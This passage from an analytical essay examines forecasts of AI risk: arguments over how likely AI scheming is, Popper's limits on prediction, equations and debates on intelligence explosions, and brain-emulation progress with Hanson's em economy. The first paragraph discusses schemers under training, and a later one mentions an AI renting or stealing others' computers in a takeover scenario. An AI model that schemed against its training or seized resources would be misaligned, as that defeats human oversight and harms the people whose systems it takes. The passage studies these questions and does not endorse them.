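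He is right that ignorance should leave scheming some weight, and Belrose and Pope are right that the count can't make it likely. But their conclusion that the chance of AI developing scheming spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less goes too far. Refuting an argument for a claim removes a reason to believe it, but doesn't justify giving the claim so low a probability. For that they need evidence that training works against schemers, and they offer only a brief sketch. They say, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

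### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper objected more generally to forecasts of this kind. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. To predict exactly what someone will discover next year, you would have to state the discovery, and then you would have already made it. Popper held that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

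Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge applies especially clearly to a self-improving AI. The AI couldn't list everything its successor will discover without discovering it first, and people who know less than the AI are even less able to. This rules out detailed scenarios in which a forecaster describes the inventions an AI would use to take over. But a forecaster can still predict that knowledge will grow, and even roughly how fast, just as a chess spectator can predict the winner without predicting the moves. Astronomers can be confident of finding more planets next year without knowing where they are. Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and instrumental convergence is a prediction of this kind. If an AI has a goal of a certain sort and nothing restrains it, it will seek resources, whatever it discovers along the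 way.

Popper's argument applies when someone turns the conditional claim into a forecast of what will happen. Whether an AI's goals are harmful, and whether anything restrains it, depends partly on what researchers discover about training and controlling AI before then, which is future knowledge. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this point about timing. In his exchange with Caplan, he said that the physicist Enrico Fermi had thought useful nuclear power was fifty years away, two years before Fermi oversaw the first working reactor, and that AI breakthroughs are just as hard to foresee. A breakthrough in controlling an AI's goals might be equally hard to foresee, and a forecaster who is nearly certain of disaster has to be nearly certain that nobody will make one in time.

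## What equations add to the argument for an intelligence explosion

Predicting an intelligence explosion means estimating how fast knowledge will grow, which Popper's argument allows. AI that improves AI might double its ability every week, which would be an explosion, or its gains might shrink each year until they hardly matter.

### The step that words leave open

Chalmers's three premises take AI to the human level, then past it, then far beyond it. He supports the first by pointing to brain emulation and to evolution, an unintelligent process that produced human intelligence. The second relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that can itself be improved to produce more intelligent AI. Programming and machine learning probably qualify, but having children doesn't, because parents can't adjust the process to produce ever more intelligent generations. If people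 reach human-level AI by an extendible method, they can improve the method to make AI that exceeds the human level.

The third premise depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Chalmers assumes that this help does not shrink, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He stated the thesis in a 2012 reply to critics, quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). Within a certain class of systems, if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design are more intelligent than those the other can design by the same amount.

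If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are, and each machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, then the 73rd machine is over a thousand times as intelligent as people, on whatever scale gives these percentages a meaning. If each gain is instead half as large as the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), every machine still builds a more intelligent successor, but no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than people.

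Good argued only that a better machine could design an even better one, which is true of both series. The proportionality thesis rules out the series that stalls, but it needs quantitative evidence.

### One equation, three futures

A short equation shows how much depends on those amounts. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI, on a scale where it starts at 1, and measure time in years:

dI/dt = 0.5 · I^k

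The left-hand side is the rate at which I increases. The 0.5 sets the initial rate, and the exponent k determines how much an increase in intelligence speeds up further improvement. If k is 1, doubling I doubles the rate of improvement, which is roughly what Chalmers assumes. If k is 0.5, doubling I raises the rate by about 41%, and if k is 1.5, it nearly triples the rate.

| k | Years until I = 2 | Until I = 10 | Until I = 1,000 | Until I = 1,000,000 |
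|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 122 | 3,996 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.87 | 3.996 |

With k at 1.5, I passes every finite value before the end of the fourth year. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The equation must stop being accurate before then, and nobody takes the result as a forecast of infinite intelligence.

In every row of the table, smarter systems make still smarter systems at an increasing rate, so we can't use that description to predict whether a thousandfold improvement will take four years or more than a century. Watching the early stages wouldn't help much either, because the first doubling takes between 1.2 and 1.7 years in all three cases.

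The starting pace matters too. If it were 8 in the equation instead of 0.5, AI with k at 0.5 would reach 1,000 in under eight years, sooner than AI with k at 1 would at the original pace.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of self-improvement in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. They agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson traced their disagreement to the abstractions each relied on, meaning the general concepts and models they used to understand particular cases.

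Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has tools for improving its own tools and plans to keep improving them in private until it can take over the world. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. One real project came close to trying this. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

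Hanson argued that because anyone can invent an abstraction, people should approach an unfamiliar subject with abstractions that researchers have already tested on familiar ones. So he preferred theories of economic growth, which hundreds of economists had worked on for decades. In his account, history consists of long periods of steady growth separated by a few sudden jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. The places that first had farming or industry gained only a limited lead because others could copy them.

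Yudkowsky replied that patterns like these last only as long as their causes do. Engineers can calculate a rocket's path before launch because they can predict how each part will behave. People can estimate how long a software project will take better by looking at similar projects than by imagining its stages. But when something new changes the underlying causes, he thought, past cases are a poor guide. The best anyone can do then is use what he called the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing loose conclusions where the considerations point strongly one way.

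His main example was Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Human engineers had kept it going while their brains ran at a constant speed. He argued that if minds that ran a million times faster did the engineering, progress ought to speed up, although he couldn't say by how much.

Each man found real weaknesses in the other's method. Yudkowsky pointed out that several abstractions can fit the same data. In one growth theory, people create ideas by combining existing ones, say three at a time, which gives far more ideas than anyone could explore. Data may support the claim that ideas outnumber the people to explore them, but they would fit any other theory with that implication equally well, so they don't support the arithmetic about combinations in particular. Hanson compared the claim that an AI will either stall or explode to the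 business plans of internet start-ups, in which sales grow slowly and then shoot up. A founder might show that half of all conceivable models of demand predict enormous growth, yet very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions.

Yudkowsky also doubted that economists had tested their models on anything like the case in dispute. He asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have continued at the same pace if the computers of 1970 could have run researchers as capable as people. Hanson offered his own paper, which used a standard growth model to describe an economy with computer-based workers. Yudkowsky objected that the workers in it became cheaper but never faster. Hanson answered that economists normally treat labour as a single quantity that already combines the number of workers with how fast each one thinks. Yudkowsky replied that a hundred times as many people can't do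 what the same people could do in a hundred times as long, as software managers know well. Hanson granted that a model could reasonably treat research labour differently.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other, because each wanted evidence that the other's method couldn't supply. Economists had tested Hanson's models on economies where everyone thinks at about the same speed, so those tests couldn't show whether the models would still work when thinking speeds up. Yudkowsky's causal reasoning dealt with that change directly, but it produced no numbers that could be checked against past data. It would have helped to know which method had done better when they had given conflicting answers in the past, but Yudkowsky admitted that he could hardly think of a case.

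He was right that faster researchers should speed up any research that consists mostly of thinking. But this only gives the direction of the effect, which is the same for all three values of k in the table.

In a live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights before they could build one. Hanson thought a mind was more like New York, which is powerful because it contains a vast number of things. He argued that a better street plan in an empty desert would not attract many people away from New York.

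### Yudkowsky's call for a theory of returns

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked for a quantitative theory of the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". These returns are how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its existing intelligence to obtain better algorithms or more and faster hardware.

Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads on average to more than one other, and dies away if it leads to fewer. The average in Fermi's pile was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. Had the average been 1.0006 with no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi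 understood the atoms well enough to know this beforehand. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understands minds that well, but he hoped that people could at least work out whether self-improvement would die away or keep going.

He sketched an argument for each of three outcomes. First, many computing problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that reinvests its gains might soon gain almost nothing more. Second, AI might join a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and growth would speed up gradually. Third, an AI could redesign its own mind, which no human inventor has been able to do, and its growth might then be far faster than anything in economic history.

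Yudkowsky favoured the last of these, partly because of how human intelligence evolved. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain in intelligence does not seem to have been much harder to achieve than the one before. If steady selection pressure produced steady gains, an AI whose effort to improve itself increases with its intelligence should improve at an increasing rate. This inference assumes that the two steps were equal gains on some scale of intelligence, and that engineers face much the same difficulties as evolution. Hanson had already objected in 2008 that the size difference between human and chimpanzee brains, only a factor of four, was far from enough to show that returns don't diminish.

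Other facts on Yudkowsky's list suggest diminishing returns. For example, the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law of growth covers every case, and that a good theory would have to explain all the cases together.

Yudkowsky also borrowed a warning from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the American central bank tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relationship changed. Yudkowsky expected trends produced by human researchers to change in the same way once AI did the research. People who preferred to judge by past cases couldn't agree on which cases to use. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose earlier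 jumps in economic growth, and an online commenter chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which have come true.

Yudkowsky proposed three steps. The first was to write each person's view as a set of curves, along with the historical facts that the person thinks rule out other curves. The second was to put all the views into a common form, so that readers could see which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The third was to take a wide range of possible curves, give more weight to simple and regular ones and less to those that fit history badly, and see what the weighted curves predict. Even then, he expected only a few crude answers, mostly yes or no.

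He thought one of those answers would be that an intelligence explosion happens, because history seemed to him to rule out most of the regular curves that don't lead to one. But he hadn't done the calculation, so this was still a verbal argument about what a calculation would show. He added that he would trust his reasoning about growth curves less if it didn't have a simpler version, "Smart minds build even smarter minds." This simpler version is true for every value of k in the table.

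### Objections to the growth premise

Critics of the intelligence explosion have also used equations. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If an AI's optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence and its recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) points out that recalcitrance might rise too. If it also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is only linear.

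Benthall then looks at how recalcitrant one important ability would be. He chooses prediction, because it helps with almost any goal, and he pictures an AI that starts with prior probabilities and revises them as data come in. There are four ways for it to predict better:

- It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
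- It could start with better prior probabilities, but these are by definition whatever it did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them.
- It can get better data, but these have to come from the outside world.

He concludes that an AI can't get very far by rewriting its own code, but says this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

These limits exist, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far away they are. An AI that could become a million times faster before it reached the limit of its hardware would still have plenty of room for an explosion. His point about prior probabilities applies to a single reasoner, but an AI that designs successors could try many designs and keep the ones that learn best, as human researchers do. An AI could also get more hardware. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it rents or steals other people's computers as well as changing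 its own code.

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, draws more on the history of research. It argues that good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and that improving one part of a process soon exposes bottlenecks in the others. Computer chips are the standard example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimated that keeping up with Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But a self-improving AI would also be adding researchers, so this trend may not be a strong reason to expect self-improvement to fade.

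### Growth models with digital researchers

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, explains how recent models weigh these two effects. Several of them start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way more. The exponent β is above 0, and it is higher when good ideas run out faster. If the number of researchers stays the same, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

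Tom Davidson and colleagues adapted this equation in 2026. They assume that AI can do research as well as people can, and they use A for the AI's efficiency, or how much work it does per unit of computing power. The amount of research labour is then computing power multiplied by A, so a gain in efficiency has the same effect as hiring more researchers. If computing power stays the same, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The exponent 1 + λ − β corresponds to k in the earlier equation, and it is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. This means that A's percentage growth rate keeps rising if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the effect of easy ideas running out.

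If the density of transistors on chips doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. In Jones's equation, these rates imply that β is only about a fifth of λ. Each doubling of density required about 14% more researchers than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the amount of research that digital workers could do, the feedback would have been much more than enough for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had noticed the same pattern at Intel, where research spending grew exponentially but took longer to double than chip power did.

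This is a good reply to Thorstad's point about ideas, but it doesn't answer his point about bottlenecks. Chips also need factories, which have become more expensive, and digital researchers might not be able to build them any faster. The calculation assumes that digital researchers could take over all of the research, not just the parts easiest to automate.

As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, a model of this kind isn't strictly about an intelligence explosion. The AI does more and more work but never becomes more intelligent. The result may therefore be a rough lower limit, since a real AI could also work on its intelligence. These models therefore also leave out the hardest part of the question, which is how to measure intelligence and how much of it each improvement would add.

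*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from trends in research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort should grow far faster than before. The paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress is likely to take less than ten years.

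How much effort that would require depends on λ. If each doubling of research effort makes progress 50% faster, progress at ten times the present rate requires about 50 times as much effort. If each doubling makes progress only 10% faster, it requires about 19 million times as much, even if ideas don't become harder to find.

The trends are also uncertain. The paper estimates that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, but its 90% range for 2022 to 2024 is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Five years of growth at the low rate would multiply computing power by nearly 8, and at the high rate by about 230,000.

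### The length of each cycle

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time. (The late neutrons in Fermi's pile had a similar effect, since they slowed the reaction enough for him to control it.)

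In the most explosive row of the earlier table, where k is 1.5 and the AI improves continuously, I has become infinite by year four. If the AI instead improves only once a year, by the amount the equation gives for its level at the start of that year, I reaches only 8.8 after four years and passes 1,000 after eight. With yearly improvements, I can't become infinite in a finite time, however high k is, because the AI will have had only a finite number of improvements.

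The paper proves that when growth happens in discrete cycles, a singularity requires the lengths of the cycles to add up to a finite total while the improvements add up without limit. If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, adding 1 to the AI's ability each time is enough for a singularity. If the cycles shrink more slowly, to a half of the original length, then a third, then a quarter, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity however much the AI improves in each cycle.

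Generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, according to the paper. An AI might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but better ways to train a model take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The fastest feedback loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly unless the other parts improved too.

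According to the paper, it is therefore plausible that growth would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research and speed up as AI took over the work. It would settle into a much faster exponential once the cycles couldn't get any shorter, and eventually level off. Ability that rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after wouldn't reach a singularity even if the pattern continued forever, though it might look as if it were heading for one. Such growth could still be dangerous, since the paper notes that speeding up ordinary progress tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of it into each year.

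Physical experiments may also keep cycles long. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models researchers who test one hypothesis at a time, with each test taking the same time for everyone. Intelligence is the probability of going straight to the best hypothesis instead of picking at random. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful. A researcher who goes straight to the best hypothesis a tenth of the time succeeds on 19% of tests. A perfect researcher succeeds on every test and is therefore only about five times as fast. Even if useful hypotheses were extremely rare, the perfect researcher would be at most ten times as fast.

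That ceiling comes mostly from how Luuk defines intelligence. In the model, even a brilliant researcher can't invent a quicker test, run several tests at once, or learn enough from one test to skip the next. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. Much of AI research is digital, but testing an idea may require training a large model.

### What measurements could show

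People already use AI for parts of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the examples of finding better ways to train neural networks, helping to write code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them. A developer could measure what share of its research AI does, but that share is neither k nor the generation time. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would go five times as fast, by Amdahl's law. This would be a one-off gain unless the faster research produced AI that sped up research further.

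Developers could try to measure the feedback by checking whether each gain in ability makes the next one come faster. The paper treats such measurements as evidence but not proof, because whether growth runs away depends on the returns at every later level of ability. The feedback might weaken or strengthen after developers measure it.

The measurements are also rough, and small errors matter most when k is close to 1. In the equation with the 0.5, AI takes about 60 years to reach a million if k is 0.9, but about 15 years if k is 1.1, and in that case it becomes infinite after 20. The paper suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, which should be easier to measure than intelligence.

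The choice of scale can also change what a measurement seems to show. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly over the years, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Taking logarithms doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, though, because if a quantity becomes infinite at a certain time, so does its logarithm.

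Some other changes of scale do affect it. Suppose researchers measure an AI by the average time it works before making a mistake. If it stops making mistakes, this figure becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%. The research organisation METR uses a somewhat similar measure, the "time horizon", which is how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI can complete with a given reliability. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still lack creativity or be slow to learn from experience.

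Equations have made the argument much easier to criticise. Good could write that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but someone who uses one of these models has to say what A measures, why λ should be greater than β and how short the cycles can become, and a critic can dispute each of these separately. The numbers available for such models, however, come from human researchers and existing AI systems. Applying them to machines far beyond the human level assumes that the same relationships still hold there, an assumption that Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on in 2008.

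## Forecasting a world with brain emulations

An emulation would start out as a copy of a person, which seems to avoid the problem Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle in 2008. Economists have studied people, not machines far beyond the human level. If an emulation behaves as the original person would, forecasters already know a good deal about how it would respond to boredom, a pay rise or a threat, and they don't have to guess the goals of an unfamiliar mind.

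The engineering also looks easier to forecast. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote that emulation has a well-defined goal, which engineers could apparently reach by extending current technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford that deliberately left out the social consequences. Forecasting those requires different evidence, because microscopes and computer models can show whether anyone is close to building an emulation, but not how emulations would affect wages.

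### Scanning, translation and simulation

According to the roadmap, people have to scan a brain before they can emulate it. In the most developed methods, they chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software then has to translate the images into a model by tracing every neuron, finding the synapses where neurons connect, and estimating how strong each connection is. Finally, a computer has to simulate the model, together with enough of a body and surroundings to give the brain something to sense and control.

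Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that to emulate a brain, engineers mainly need a database of its parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, not a full theory of how brains produce thought. If so, Chalmers's worry about missing algorithms would not apply, because an emulation would copy its algorithms from the brain.

Nobody knows how much detail the database needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. At level 1, a model represents only broad mental functions. Level 4 represents networks of neurons and the electrical pulses, or spikes, they send. Level 5 adds the voltages and ion channels in each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Deeper levels add proteins and then single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum effects. More detailed models need more computing power but less understanding of what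 each brain region does. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants favoured levels 4 to 6, though two thought that early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9.

The technical forecast depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that at some level the finer details stop mattering individually. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following each atom, but turbulent water lacks scale separation because tiny eddies can change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent water in this respect. Experiments could refute the assumption, because researchers can emulate a small piece of nervous tissue at one level of detail and check whether it behaves like the original.

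### Where each step stands

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, surveyed progress since the roadmap in four kinds of animal and in humans. This table follows their survey:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Recording of living neurons | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half at once | 136 neurons steer a virtual worm towards a chemical |
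| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% at once, too slowly to catch every spike | Some circuits, including one that holds a robot fish steady in a current |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Whole brain, but not cell by cell | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% at once | Pieces of cortex |
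| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Tiny areas, in patients | Very simplified tests of computing capacity |

Mapping has advanced furthest. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The actual costs would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images for one human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026) reported that a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons, appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so the map includes the route from the brain to the muscles.

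Computing power is a smaller obstacle to brain emulation than one might expect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern chip could do the arithmetic to simulate a mouse brain with simplified neurons in real time, though the model would need four to seven times as much memory as the chip has. Kurzweil and others predicted when emulation would arrive by extrapolating computer speed, which was the part of the problem that industry was already solving for other reasons.

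The main difficulty is translation. According to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), a wiring map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of a synapse, or the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers need recordings from living brains to fill these gaps, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain infeasible in mammals for the foreseeable future. They hope that researchers can learn in small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and then apply the same rule to larger animals.

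A fly brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 shows how much wiring alone can predict. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set each connection's strength to its number of synapses times a single constant. They chose the constant so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The simulated brain was silent unless stimulated, and it lacked most of the chemical signals that change a real fly's mood and alertness. Even so, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones flies need in order to start feeding.

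This is impressive, but a fly is an easier case than a mammal. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. An emulation of a particular person would have to capture exactly what that person has learned.

### A wiring map is not an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but when asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event, or report that it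 couldn't.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. Its co-founder called this the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The brain was essentially Shiu's model. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the code for the brain but not for the new part, its connection to the body. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

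That connection needs scrutiny, because the original scan covered only the brain. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that Eon could not trace the real motor neurons, so it linked signals from the brain to movement patterns in existing body software. The virtual fly also can't form long-term memories, because the connections in the model never change. The roadmap's milestone for an insect is an emulation "with learning", and it suggests a stricter test, which is to train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers. (The press credited Eon's fly with 91% or 95% accuracy, depending on the outlet, but the tests of the 2024 model covered feeding and grooming, and researchers have catalogued over 100 distinct behavioural states in flies.)

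After the new map came out in September, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not carry a signal all the way from sensing to movement. The person who made a fly play the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had learned one track and could not play others. Mineault judged that "we have not uploaded flies".

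An experiment from a few weeks earlier shows how misleading such videos can be. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three co-authors connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly body. Worms have no legs, so a separate neural network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body then walked very much like a fly. The worm's wiring can't explain this walk, so it must have come mostly from the added network. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a brain has been copied faithfully, at least when a flexible program connects the brain to the body.

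This also affects the social forecast. People would probably test the first human emulations in familiar situations, such as conversations with relatives. A world full of emulations would be unfamiliar in almost every respect, and an emulation that had passed the tests by imitating a person's behavior, without reproducing its causes, might behave quite differently there.

### Hanson's chain from cheap copies to low wages

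The most detailed social forecast is Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in which "em" means an emulation. *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on Sandberg's blog, describes it as either an economics textbook or "science fiction without any characters". Hanson assumes that ems become cheap before any other kind of AI can do most jobs, and that nobody understands the copied brains well enough to change them much. He then uses theories that most experts in economics, psychology and other fields already accept to work out what ems' cities, jobs, families and politics would be like.

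His argument about wages begins with the claim that once someone has paid to scan a good engineer, each additional copy of her costs only the hardware it runs on. The argument assumes that ems can do real jobs and that the hardware costs less than a human salary. It would fail if the first ems needed computers worth millions of dollars each, or if a company that owned the best scans charged high fees for using them.

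The supply of labour then grows quickly. A human takes about twenty years to become a worker, but an employer could make a thousand copies of an em engineer in an afternoon. Hanson has to assume that somebody makes a copy whenever it would earn more than it costs. Even if most ems refused to be copied, the result would be the same, because copies of a single willing engineer could fill every vacancy. Governments could prevent this growth by limiting the number of copies, but only if they could also stop other countries from allowing more.

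As supply grows, wages fall towards the cost of running a copy. Suppose engineers earn $30 an hour and a copy costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone who makes a copy gains $29 an hour, so people keep making copies until the gain is nearly gone. One guess, in the discussion under Bayesian Investor (2016), a review of the book, is that typical pay would be about 10% above the cost of staying alive. Human workers could not live on that and would have to depend on property, savings or charity.

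Thomas Malthus made much the same argument about people and food in 1798. Wages in Britain then rose for two centuries, partly because technology improved quickly and richer families chose to have fewer children. Ems' wages are less likely to rise in this way, because a few enthusiastic copiers would be enough to drive them down.

The number of copies this takes depends on the rest of the economy. In a common textbook model, where labour earns two-thirds of all income and the stock of other equipment stays fixed, wages are inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of labour. A fall from $30 to $1 would take 27,000 times as much labour, and more if factories and tools multiplied too. If chip makers could not keep up with demand, the price of hardware would rise. Wages would still fall to the cost of running a copy, but that cost could stay high for years, and the extra money would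 go to the owners of the chips.

When wages barely cover the cost of running an em, only the most productive ems get work. If running an em costs $1 an hour and the best engineer produces $1.05 of value, an engineer who is 10% less productive produces about $0.95, which doesn't cover her running cost. In today's economy she would accept slightly lower pay, but as an em she would have no job. Hanson therefore expects copies of a few hundred exceptional people to do most of the work, and he expects these people to be able, focused and willing to work most of their waking hours. This assumes that employers can identify the most productive people and that those people stay the most productive after being copied thousands of times. The argument would fail if customers valued variety or if the best people refused to be scanned.

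The evidence for these steps is uneven. The effect of cheap supply on prices is about as well established as anything in economics, but no economist has observed a labour market in which one personality could be chosen and copied a million times. A reader who used the product rule to combine the steps would also have to guess their probabilities, because the theories Hanson uses don't include estimates of how likely those theories are to fail for ems.

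### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, was willing to suspend his disbelief about the technology, but he complained in a review for the economics website Econlib (2016) that Hanson did not reason rigorously from that premise. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, he praised many of the book's points but called other claims "speculative to insane".

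Caplan's most damaging objection is about which people would be copied. He asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who want nothing for themselves, and treat them as slaves. Employers could also threaten ems with pain or sudden death, he said. Hanson had described ems with careers, friends and leisure. Caplan argued that everything depends on who gets copied, and that no standard academic theory covers this. If he was right about the robot-like workers, he said, "at least 90% of Robin's details are wrong".

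Hanson quoted this on his blog, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, and answered that how docile ems are made little difference to most of the book. He then challenged Caplan to check some pages at random. Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* takes up the challenge with five pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology.

One of the five pages, page 189, predicts that an em economy will grow faster than ours, partly because fiercer competition will replace inefficient practices sooner. Docile ems would, if anything, strengthen that prediction. Predictions about how ems spend their evenings would hold up less well if ems were docile. The test was a sensible way to find out how much of the book depends on one disputed assumption, but five pages is a small sample, and a prediction that doesn't depend on that assumption could still be wrong for other reasons.

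Hanson expected the em economy to double about every month, a 4,096-fold increase in a year. In an assessment for Econlib (2016), Caplan objected that Hanson had no good evidence for this. Hanson had reasoned partly from history. By his estimates, the economy of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, that of farmers every 1,000 years, and that of the industrial age every 15 years. The doubling time therefore shrank by a factor of 250 and then by a factor of about 67. If the next jump is of similar size, the new doubling time will be between three weeks and three months. This calculation rests on only two past jumps, and nothing in them shows that ems will cause the third.

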